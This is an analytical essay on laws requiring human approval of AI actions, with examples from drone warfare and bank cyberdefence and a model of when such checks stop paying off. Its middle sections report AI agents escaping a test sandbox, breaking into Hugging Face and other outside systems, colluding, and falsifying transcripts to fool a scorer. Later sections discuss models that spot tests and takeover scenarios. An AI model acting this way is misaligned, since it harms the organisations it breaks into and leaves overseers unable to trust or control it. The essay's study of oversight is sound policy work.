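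In Ukraine, the obstacle to human approval is often a lost connection rather than a lack of time. The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches its video and steers it by radio. When the other side jams the radio, the pilot loses control, often just before the drone reaches its target. If a person had to approve the final moment of the attack, jamming would defeat the drone. Both armies therefore have a strong reason to use software that can finish an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen. The pilot still decides what to hit, but earlier. If the drone looked for a new target after losing contact, no person would have chosen that target. Both sides also avoid jamming by steering drones through a long optical fibre, which keeps the pilot in control but adds weight and can snag.

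In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) uses this war as evidence that competition overwhelms agreements about weapons. He says both sides went from dozens to thousands of drones a month within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons, and he treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. But his figures count drones and do not show how many acted without a person. Restraint is also especially hard to achieve between two countries already at war.

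The counterargument is that each state gains if its adversary keeps human control. An enemy whose weapons wait for approval is easier to fight. It is also less likely to start a war by accident, because an officer may doubt a false alarm that software would have acted on. Each government therefore has something to offer the other, which is not true of a criminal group and a bank. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) bases its case for arms control on the idea, which it traces to the economist Thomas Schelling, that one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain.

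This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can retaliate afterwards, so the timing condition is less demanding here than it looks. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the nuclear powers adopted such second-strike forces to deter attack. A bank can similarly keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. In both cases the defender can wait for a person's approval because the first attack does not destroy its ability to retaliate or recover.

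Agreement is harder for drones, because waiting for a person's approval can lose a battle and neither side can easily check that the other is waiting. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Nothing comparable exists for AI. An army could show an inspector software that asks for a pilot's approval, then change it after the inspector left. A government might still value a promise it could not fully check, particularly for weapons whose failure would endanger both sides, but it would be unwise to rely on such a promise for its front line.

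### Permission in advance

The main reply to the timing problem is standing authorisation. People set limits in advance, the AI system acts at once within them, and people review what it did. The hypothetical bank might let its AI disconnect up to 50 computers for up to three hours whenever it detects signs of an intruder. The bank then spends no time on approval during the attack, so it needs 6 minutes instead of 21.

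The analyst still has 40 cases an hour to review and can clear only 12, but a late review now leaves a clerk without a computer for two hours instead of letting thieves empty the accounts. Unit 42 recommends this kind of automated containment, though its parent company sells security products and so has an interest in the advice.

Whether the law permits this depends on the form of the mandate.

| Form of mandate | Does it allow standing authorisation? | Time the invented bank needs |
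|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | No, unless the law treats approval of a whole class as enough | 21 minutes, plus any queue |
| Supervision with a veto | Yes | 6 minutes |
| Staffing rule covering network defence | No | However long people take to find and stop the intruder |
| Ownership rule | Yes | 6 minutes |

Under supervision with a veto, the supervisor will often see an action that takes one minute only after it is over. By then, her veto only lets her switch the system off and undo the action, if it can be undone. Under an ownership rule, the law would not even require owners to set limits, though a prudent bank would set them anyway.

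California's rule on dismissals would not allow standing authorisation, because it requires corroboration in each case. That does no harm, since a dismissal can wait a day. Legislators could likewise require approval of each large loan and allow permission in advance for network defence. They would need to define the permitted responses carefully, because criminals would look for attacks that called for a different response, and the bank would then need a person's approval and be back to 21 minutes.

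### What advance permission gives up

False alarms would be the most frequent cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wrongly disconnecting one computer costs the bank €200 in lost work and that a successful attack costs €2 million. Disconnecting the computer at once is worthwhile if at least one alert in 10,000 is real. Shutting down the whole payment system for an hour might cost €1 million, and would be worthwhile only if the alert were more likely real than not. This suggests that the bank should authorize cheap, reversible actions in advance and require a person's approval for drastic ones. But a drastic action may be the only one that stops a severe attack, and then the bank must choose between risking an expensive false alarm and risking that the attack succeeds before a person can approve the response.

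Each mistaken disconnection costs little, but at 40 alerts an hour the bank would lose €8,000 an hour to disconnections, most of them unnecessary. Ordinary use of AI may increase these losses. According to SecurityBrief, CrowdStrike found that AI agents' behaviour set off 2.5 times as many detections as human users did, as firms adopted coding assistants and other automated tools. Criminals could also deliberately trigger false alarms to make the bank's own defence shut down its business.

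Automated systems can also escalate against each other. If one state's defences treat a rival's precaution as an attack and respond at once, the rival's defences may do the same before anyone on either side understands what happened. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or even nuclear weapons. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. In these games, the models had far more freedom than a system allowed only to disconnect computers. The results are therefore better evidence against giving AI broad advance permission in a crisis than against giving it narrow permission to defend a network.

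Limiting where a system may act reduces this danger. A bank that disconnects its own computers does nothing a rival could mistake for an attack. If its AI were allowed to break into the attackers' machines, it might hit an innocent company whose computers the criminals had taken over, and that company's defences might hit back. The law already generally forbids such counterattacks.

The downsides are hardest to judge if the defender itself is misaligned. To be useful, it must be able to disconnect computers without asking, and a misaligned system could use that power to shut out the people who might stop it. AI laboratories' own agents broke into outside systems in 2026, so the risk is not purely theoretical. The bank can keep the off switch and the record of what the system did where the system cannot reach them. If the system exceeded its limits, a reviewer could see that in the record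 afterwards. But she might see nothing wrong if it had ignored an intruder, because the limits apply only to actions the system takes.

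## Misaligned AI working inside organisations that obey the law

A mandate can constrain a misaligned system inside a law-abiding bank, even though the system is not trying to comply, because the bank decides who approves payments and who can switch off the computers.

The value of human-involvement mandates here depends partly on how much misaligned AI would be working in law-abiding organisations. If misalignment is mostly an accident of training, it should turn up wherever people use AI, and these organisations use most of it. Suppose they hold 99% of the world's resources, outlaws hold the other 1%, and misaligned systems control 5% of the organisations' share. Those systems would then control almost 5% of the world's resources, about five times as much as the outlaws.

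In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their own AI had broken into other organisations' computers. The disclosures describe in unusual detail what people at the two firms noticed, and when. Readers can't use them to estimate what share of misaligned AI works inside law-abiding firms, because outlaws don't publish such reports.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Agents escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned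 tasks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to get passing scores, often on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined because it might help the others cheat.

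People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at four points, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging notes with others, and agents using the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders who handle incidents still did not know about the notes |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that nobody needed to stop it |
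| 5 July | A shared server had failed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, when its detection software, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged it. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after its own staff had traced the scanning to the test.

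OpenAI therefore had people who could stop the test, as supervision with a veto would require, but on 27 June they chose not to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Having people approve each action would have been unworkable, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule they would probably have paused the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. But staff did stop the tests on 5 July, then restarted them two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. By the next day, agents were exchanging notes again. A mandate modelled on the new rule would also have to cover the decision to restart.

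OpenAI also says the monitoring software it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be right, but the company made it after it knew what to look for.

### Breaches that nobody saw at the time

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Irregular, in which Claude models had to break into a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six runs, models attacked the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had left out its usual safeguards and monitoring to measure what the models could do, and neither company spotted the problem in the logs.

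The earliest of the three breaches happened in April, but Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It began searching 141,006 runs on 23 July and had found all three breaches by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Anthropic regards the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. Still, the models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped. A supervisor might have corrected Mythos 5 by telling it that it was on the real internet, but would probably have had to shut down Opus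 4.7. Supervision helps in both cases, and a firm often cannot tell at first whether a system is confused or misaligned.

The third case began in June, when an OpenAI agent was looking for public figures on spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* explains that the agent could not get them in the normal way from the statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, so it found a way into internal files. The agent did not reach any patient's records. No one at OpenAI seems to have been following its steps, and the company discovered the access in a later review.

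Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the access happened on 19 June and that OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, though TechRadar also mentions July. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, and the agency responsible saw the email the next day. On these dates, OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the access and another four to tell the victim.

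Except at Hugging Face, the operators found the breaches before the victims did. This supports putting legal duties on operators, which the Australian government intends to do. According to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour immediately. A new regulator will check their safety controls and be able to penalise companies, under legislation the government plans to introduce in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

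A duty on the operator still depends on controls that work. If a law had required OpenAI's agents to get a person's approval before going online, the agents that escaped in July would still have gone around the barrier without asking. An approval rule works only if the barrier holds until someone approves. A mandate for powerful systems would therefore have to come with containment requirements, which may cost more than employing the approvers.

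### How well people check

Involving people achieves little if they miss serious problems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. When agents repeatedly ask for permission, users stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias makes this worse, and people also agree with an answer more readily if they see it before forming their own. Supervisors of systems that rarely need correcting are also out of practice when a correction is needed. This is a position paper that reviews other research and reports no new experiments.

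Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Someone approving a bank transfer has more time to think, so should err less often. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as their load grew. A system that hides what it is doing should be harder to catch than the mistakes those reviewers were looking for.

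AI agents often produce more than people can read. OpenAI's agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, or about eight days without a break. Reading Anthropic's 141,006 runs at ten minutes each would take one person about 13 years of full-time work. Anthropic found its three breaches within two days of starting its review, so software presumably did most of the sorting. At this scale people can review only what software selects for them, so they depend on that software being honest and accurate.

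The record itself may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified passages, all in small ways, in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and the investigators found no agent reasoning that mentioned fooling people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

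The scorer also unexpectedly contributed to the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Much of what they did afterwards was meant to get past this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If they had not expected a check, they might have submitted the answers and stopped. A supervisor's check could have a similar effect on a misaligned system with the time and freedom to study it.

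Testing a system thoroughly before use would reduce the burden on supervisors, but it cannot replace them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release. A misaligned system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass, and the bank would then use it. Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, which was also dangerous.

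Mitchell and colleagues also worry that supervision could weaken over time. Developers often train AI on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward such proposals, which supervisors then examine even less. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system scheming. But a misaligned system that learned which faults its supervisors overlook would be much harder to catch.

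### What makes review real

Giving supervisors enough time to check what they approve can be expensive. A supervisor who must approve 400 transfers in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she needs six minutes to check the evidence, she can approve only 80 a day, and the bank must hire four more people, send her fewer transfers or let her approve transfers without checking them. A law that requires approval but doesn't limit workload leaves that choice to the bank, which will be tempted by the cheapest option.

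The supervisor must also understand what she is approving. Htin argues that current laws require a supervisor to be present without ensuring that she can supervise. He would make organisations train people on how the system fails as well as how it works, as pilots practise for engine failure. He also favours designs that deliberately slow people down. For example, a judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. That would do more than a warning about automation bias, because it leaves a record of what she thought beforehand.

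Finally, the approver must be able to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers should not benefit from the output they approve, and that firms should drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but needed a reason to do so, whereas under the new rule they need a reason to continue. This change causes some false alarms, but it might matter more than adding another approver.

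A firm can measure how often its supervisors catch errors by planting some for them to find. If it plants 100 fraudulent transfers among the real ones and an approver catches 80, her true catch rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. If she caught the same share of only 20, the range would be about 60% to 90%. The firm can give her a break or more training if her rate falls. A regulator could require the same test, and the results would be better evidence of oversight than a written policy of keeping people in the loop.

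The measured rate probably overstates how often supervisors would catch a misaligned AI. The bank's staff can plant only the kinds of fraud they have thought of, while a capable system might invent others. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know the measure will work to satisfy it.

These improvements take time and money, so a mandate strong enough to catch misaligned systems will usually slow law-abiding firms more than one that supervisors can meet just by signing. But a weak mandate could be the worst option for a bank, which would pay for approvers and wait for them without catching much.

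### Copying when the copier is misaligned

Copying preserves people's share only if their AI hands over what it gains. In Taylor's game, suppose five of the 99 cooperating players unknowingly rely on misaligned AI. They win the same shares as everyone else, but those shares go toward the AI's goals, so people end up with 94% of the prize instead of 99%.

Better copying doesn't recover the other five, because the misaligned systems copy just as well. If legislators responded to the outlaw by letting all AI act without human approval, they would help the 94 groups keep up but also remove the people who stood in the way of the five.

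Good results also would not show which systems are misaligned, because in Carlsmith's picture of the future, aligned and misaligned assistants could differ only in how they spend what they have gained. A bank that judged its AI by its profits would be pleased with both. This suggests that a mandate should have human approvers check where money and control finally go. These checks might catch much of what matters while leaving the daily work to AI, so the bank would lose little speed.

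A misaligned system could act before the final step. It could steer contracts to a favoured supplier, or write software with a weakness that it could use later. Neither action would look like a transfer of the bank's money, so a bank that checked only the final step would need another way to find them.

### When the checks stop paying for themselves

In the opening example, outlaws hold 1% of all resources, and misaligned systems covertly control 5% of the other 99%, which is 4.95% of the total. Without checks, misaligned influence is about 6%, counting the outlaws' share. If a mandate's checks catch four fifths of the hidden systems and return the resources those systems controlled to people, about 1% of all resources remains under hidden control, and misaligned influence falls to about 2%.

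If the mandate slowed no one, it would be better than having no mandate, but it gives outlaws a growth gap, *g*. Suppose the whole 2% grows faster than everything else by *g*, while without the mandate everyone grows equally fast and the 6% stays the same. For the 2% to reach 6%, its odds must rise from 0.0203 to 0.0633, or about 3.1 times as high, which takes about 1.14/*g* years by the growth formula.

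This assumes that the hidden systems the checks miss grow as fast as outlaws, perhaps by moving money out of the firm. If they stayed inside the firm, they would grow only as fast as it does, and the mandate would stay ahead for longer.

| Growth gap per year | Mandate stays ahead if hidden systems grow as fast as outlaws | Mandate stays ahead if hidden systems grow only as fast as their firms |
|---|---|---|
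| 0.1 | 11 years | 17 years |
| 0.5 | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 7 months | 10 months |

At a gap of 0.1, a parliament would have a decade or more to learn whether the checks worked. At a gap of 2, it would have about seven months, less than the eight the EU needed to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. If nobody changed the mandate after that, misaligned influence would pass 50% within two years of the start, whereas without the mandate it would still be 6%. A mandate that helps now could therefore be disastrous later, so whether to adopt one depends partly on whether legislators can repeal it in time.

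The growth gap affects the result more than the other numbers do, as these variations on the first column show.

| Change to the example | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 years | 7 months |
| Checks catch half of the hidden systems | 5.6 years | 3 months |
| Checks catch a fifth | 1.9 years | 5 weeks |
| Hidden systems control 1% of law-abiding resources | 5.2 years | 3 months |
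| Hidden systems control 20% | 16 years | 10 months |
| Outlaws start with 10% of all resources | 3.3 years | 2 months |

None of the evidence above measures how often people catch a covertly misaligned system, so the figure of four fifths is a guess, and so is 5%. Four other assumptions matter too:

- Catching a system means removing it for good. When OpenAI's staff stopped the tests on 5 July and restarted them two days later, they had caught something, but it came back.
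- Misaligned influence stays at 6% when nobody checks. Hidden systems might instead help one another to take more, as the agents on the message board did, and then the mandate would stay ahead for longer.
- Better checks don't widen the growth gap. In practice they probably would, because they take more of people's time.
- The outlaws keep all their gains, and everything they control counts as misaligned influence. This is too pessimistic about most human criminals, who want money and will probably spend much of it on ordinary things.

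The example also assumes that misalignment is spread evenly across firms, but most firms buy AI from a few developers. The 5% might instead be the chance that the model nearly everyone uses is misaligned. The 6% average would then not show the small chance of losing almost everything, and people who fear that outcome should value checks more than the table suggests.

Checks might also work better in that situation. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same misaligned model and each firm's supervisor has only a 1% chance of catching it. If the supervisors' chances are independent, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and she could warn the other 999 firms. If they all miss it for the same reason, 1,000 supervisors are no better than one. A supervisor who catches the model would also have to pass on what she found, which did not happen inside OpenAI in May. Australia's planned duty to report would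 help, and it would hardly slow any firm down.

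## Stopping outlaws instead of copying them

A country can arrest its bank robbers, so it doesn't need to be better at robbery than they are. Christiano's essay on strategy-stealing ends with much the same point, that in practice a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad. A mandate makes it harder to copy outlaws, so a society that adopts one has to rely more on stopping them, by finding them and removing their resources.

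Suppression can also work where copying would fail even without a mandate. People who want to survive can't credibly threaten to release a plague, but they can arrest someone who makes that threat. Christiano expects copying to fail when one side has strong scruples about how it gains resources and the other has none, unless the majority agrees to "crush anyone unscrupulous." He adds that if an AI gains an advantage by saving more than people do, a majority could take some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

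The majority has to act together to do any of this. Christiano thinks AI systems may have goals that are easier to state precisely than people's, which would help the systems compromise with each other. Systems with 1% of resources could then form one very efficient coalition, while the people with the other 99% failed to form 99 equally efficient ones. He doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because people who want flexible influence can divide what they gain fairly and decide later how to use it. Police forces may find it harder to act together, since an escaped system's servers, bank account and human helpers could be in three different countries.

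Law-abiding actors must also remain a majority. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than people could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, which would give the AI systems the advantage if they coordinated.

### How much the majority must remove

In the growth model, outlaws' odds multiply by e^(*gt*) over *t* years, where *g* is the growth gap. Suppose that authorities also remove outlaws' resources at a yearly rate *r*, on top of any losses that the gap already includes. The odds then multiply by

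e^((*g* − *r*)*t*).

The outlaws' share falls whenever *r* is greater than *g*. To keep it constant, the authorities must remove a fraction 1 − e^(−*g*) of the outlaws' resources each year.

| Growth gap per year | Removal needed each year | Removal needed each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4% |
| 2 | 86% | 15% |

The first row is the gap that arises if a mandate halves growth in an economy that would otherwise grow by 3% a year. Police could perhaps manage the enforcement needed to offset it. At a gap of 0.5, they would have to shut down about two in five outlaw groups every year. If each raid took only half of a group's resources, they would have to raid the average group once a year. Criminals today keep most of what they earn, so few police forces are likely to come close to either rate.

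The average removal rate can also be misleading. Suppose outlaws hold 1% of all resources and the gap is 0.5. Careless outlaws hold 0.9%, and police remove their resources at a rate of 1 a year. Careful outlaws hold the other 0.1%, and police never find them. The average rate starts at 0.9, well above the gap, and the outlaws' share falls to about 0.6% after two years. But the careful outlaws keep growing, so the total is back at 1% after about four and a half years and reaches 10% a little over nine years from the start. Suppression therefore has to outpace the outlaws who are hardest to find, and early success against the others is weak evidence that it will.

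### What outlaws need from everyone else

The escaped system in the opening example rents its servers, so the hosting company can switch it off. It needs accounts to receive and spend money, and banks can freeze them. To grow, it needs more chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. It also needs so much more electricity that its use would attract attention. Firms can refuse to trade with a business that hides its owners. Police can enter buildings, seize machines, arrest human helpers and make companies hand over records.

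These measures differ greatly in speed. A bank can freeze an account in minutes, while a criminal investigation may take months and a request to a foreign court may take even longer. Cutting off money and servers is therefore the best early response to an outlaw that grows quickly, even if the police later need to seize its machines to stop it for good.

Refusing to sell to an outlaw achieves little if someone else will sell to it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves a version of this for bargaining between people and AI. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group with no more than it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the goods. By the same reasoning, a hosting company that turns away an escaped system barely slows it down if another company will take its money. The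 companies all have to refuse, which probably requires a law that makes them check their customers. But an outlaw that breaks into other people's machines doesn't need a hosting company.

Whoever controls a scarce input gains power and may not use it for everyone's benefit. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small elite controls the computing that AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI cares nothing for people. The rest of the population needs the AI to be well aligned much earlier to stay better off.

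### When outlaws no longer need anyone

Mohseni asks how long people can rely on this kind of power. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its normal productivity that it keeps without people's help. If bargaining fails, people can also damage the AI, and *γ* is that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. People need some share, *x*, to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for them will agree to leave them more than that only if

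*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

The first term on the right is how much the AI needs people, and the second is how much people can hurt it. In Mohseni's formula for human well-being, *x* is a quarter if AI has made resources four times as productive in people's hands. If *θ* is 0.6, the first term is 0.4, which is more than the quarter people need. If *θ* is 0.9, the first term is only 0.1, and people must be able to destroy more than 15% of the AI's potential output to make up the difference. Even then, people may end up worse off than before AI if the AI bargains well, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would get if the talks failed.

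The damage people can do also matters less as AI becomes more productive. If people can destroy 30 units of output, *γ* is 0.3 when the AI could produce 100 units, but only 0.01 when it could produce 3,000. Mohseni concludes that once the AI neither needs nor fears people, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them.

This conclusion depends on assumptions that Mohseni states but doesn't prove, mainly that AI will become more independent and harder to hurt as it improves. Full independence would require AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can build everything computing needs, including chips. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, AI may never become independent. Mohseni also accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything people have would leave them no worse off. But an AI could harm people without violence by outbidding them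 for land and energy.

The model also treats AI as a single party facing all of humanity, while most AI in the examples here works for law-abiding principals. If those systems are aligned, the majority's ability to hurt outlaws will improve along with the outlaws' AI, and *γ* need not shrink. Mohseni would answer that the outcome then depends on the enforcers. Laws could protect people after they had lost their own power over AI, but either another AI that cared about people or a constraint built into the AI itself would have to enforce them.

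Outlaws would become independent at very different times. A large state already grows its own food and generates its own power, though it may still import advanced chips. A ransomware group needs victims who can pay, so it may never be independent. An escaped system could run on stolen computing power for a while, but would need factories to replace machines as they wore out. Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of what it needs still requires people. Waiting for a capability threshold before acting could backfire, because an AI that expects governments to shut it down for being too capable has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned.

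### What the law lets defenders do

Outlaws can break laws that their pursuers must obey. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI that does what its principals want could stop equally powerful AI that is able to take over the world. The defenders' principals are people and organisations that courts can hold liable, so the defending AI must stay within the law. The attacker can copy itself onto any server it hacks, manipulate people and hire helpers with stolen money.

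Defensive AI could take five legal forms, in their account, and each has limits.

| Legal form | What it could do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Defend its clients' own systems | Has few legal options on anyone else's machines |
| Police | Stop an AI that is breaking the law | Must wait for a crime, and can act only on its own territory |
| Army | Act against foreign opponents under the law of war | Usually can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
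| Security service | Act secretly, at home or abroad | Risks escalation if someone discovers its actions |
| Sovereign, an AI that has taken over the functions of a state | Whatever the constitution allows | May need voters' approval, which they might refuse |

The army and the security service can reach an outlaw abroad, but a state that sheltered it might treat their actions as an attack. The police might face an AI that gains a great deal of power without committing a crime, perhaps by persuading people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. Large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around market manipulation rules that legislators wrote for human traders. The police could not act against such agents until the law changed.

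A mandate gives defenders one more law to obey. Legislators can exempt network defence from human approval, as earlier examples showed, but they would have to loosen many other laws to let defenders do everything attackers can. Barten and Martin think loosening the rules for defensive AI would be hard to get passed and might itself be dangerous.

The law also gives defenders things that outlaws can't easily get. Barten and Martin mention money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. For example, a court order can freeze every account a suspect holds at a bank, and a hosting company will give police records that it would not give a criminal. Police have long had to obey laws that criminals ignore, and crime remains a small part of the economy in most countries. This precedent is less reassuring for an AI that can copy itself, because stopping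 one copy leaves the others running.

Barten and Martin's most serious objection is what they call the single domain theorem. If winning in one area is enough for a takeover, an attacker who wins there defeats the whole defence, however strong it is elsewhere. The theorem is true almost by definition, so the important question is whether such an area exists. They suggest that making an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough. Their judgement, which they call speculative, is that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyberattacks.

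They propose overlapping defences, so that one catches what another misses. Defences can overlap within a decisive area as well as across several. In biology, for example, companies that make DNA to order can check who wants dangerous sequences, health services can watch for new diseases, and laboratories can prepare to make vaccines quickly. An attacker would have to get past all of these to win in that area.

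If outlaws have a 2% chance each year of a decisive attack, whatever their share of resources, the chance of at least one such attack is about 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. Halving their share from 1% to 0.5% would reduce that risk only if it led to fewer or weaker attempts. A government that feared such an attack would do better to look for the few outlaws with the necessary skills and equipment than to seize as much criminal money as it could.

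### Whether good AI could defend the world

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He expects that in many scenarios, powerful and well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect the world from ones that have escaped control. Attacking can be easier than defending, the good AGIs may have too few resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. He thinks defenders would need to prevent dangerous AGIs from appearing at all, and he doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

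Byrnes sees three drastic options that might work. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that do not let people correct them, or build an enormous defence system after an AGI causes a catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AGI so aggressively and because a mistake could be disastrous.

His point about trust bears most directly on mandates, which legislators impose because they don't fully trust AI systems to act without approval. If Byrnes is right, requiring approval for defence could mean losing to an escaped AGI, but dropping the requirement would mean trusting a system that nobody yet has good reason to trust. His second option also gives up people's power to correct the system, which even the lightest mandate tries to preserve, so a society that chose it would depend entirely on having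 solved alignment.

How much this matters depends on how capable outlaws' AI becomes. Seth Herd, who also writes about AI risk, commented that Barten and Martin's defences would work against AGI but not against AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects them to provide months to years of extra safety, which might be enough time to do something more lasting. In the long run, he thinks only stopping the spread of such AI, or a benevolent takeover, is likely to work. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* he suggests that an AGI could attack rivals' data centres with drones or use faked messages to set off nuclear launches, and he notes that explosions are harder to stop than to cause.

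Outlaws in 2026 do not seem to have anything like this power. Hugging Face noticed the agents that broke into its systems, though the agents were not trying to take anything over. Suppression can work against opponents at that level, and it can delay stronger ones by making it harder for them to get models and chips. Byrnes's argument gives little reason to stop trying, but it suggests that suppression will eventually fail if escaped AI becomes strong enough for a single success to be decisive.

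### Who does the enforcing

Police may need to give AI the freedom that a mandate denies to banks. If outlaws act in seconds and open thousands of accounts, a police force that approves every step by hand may never reach the removal rate it needs. But much of the work is searching records, which changes nothing until someone acts on the results. A mandate could let AI do the searching and reserve arrests and the use of force for people, since these seldom have to happen within seconds.

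Freezing accounts is a harder case. Suppose a country has 100 million bank accounts and outlaws control 10,000 of them. AI flags 99% of the outlaws' accounts and one in a thousand of the rest. Of the roughly 110,000 flagged accounts, about ten in eleven belong to innocent people. Spending half an hour on each would take 55,000 hours, or a year's work for 27 full-time human reviewers. Any government can afford that, but the outlaws could move their money long before the reviewers reached them. If the AI flagged as many new accounts every day, the country would need about 10,000 reviewers.

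A standing authorisation to freeze any flagged account for 24 hours would catch the money in time, and people would then decide which accounts to keep frozen. But in the daily version, about 100,000 innocent people would lose access to their accounts every day. Better software would reduce the number, and a government could limit the rule to large transfers, but it would still have to accept some harm to innocent people.

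Carlsmith's fear of totalitarian control concerns the same drawback on a larger scale. Such control could include banning certain kinds of AI and limiting reproduction, military power and technological progress. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He says people who favour such control tend to picture the best version of it and may get a much worse one. He also notes that technologies that would let a few people destroy everything raise the same problem, so some of this control might be necessary even without a mandate.

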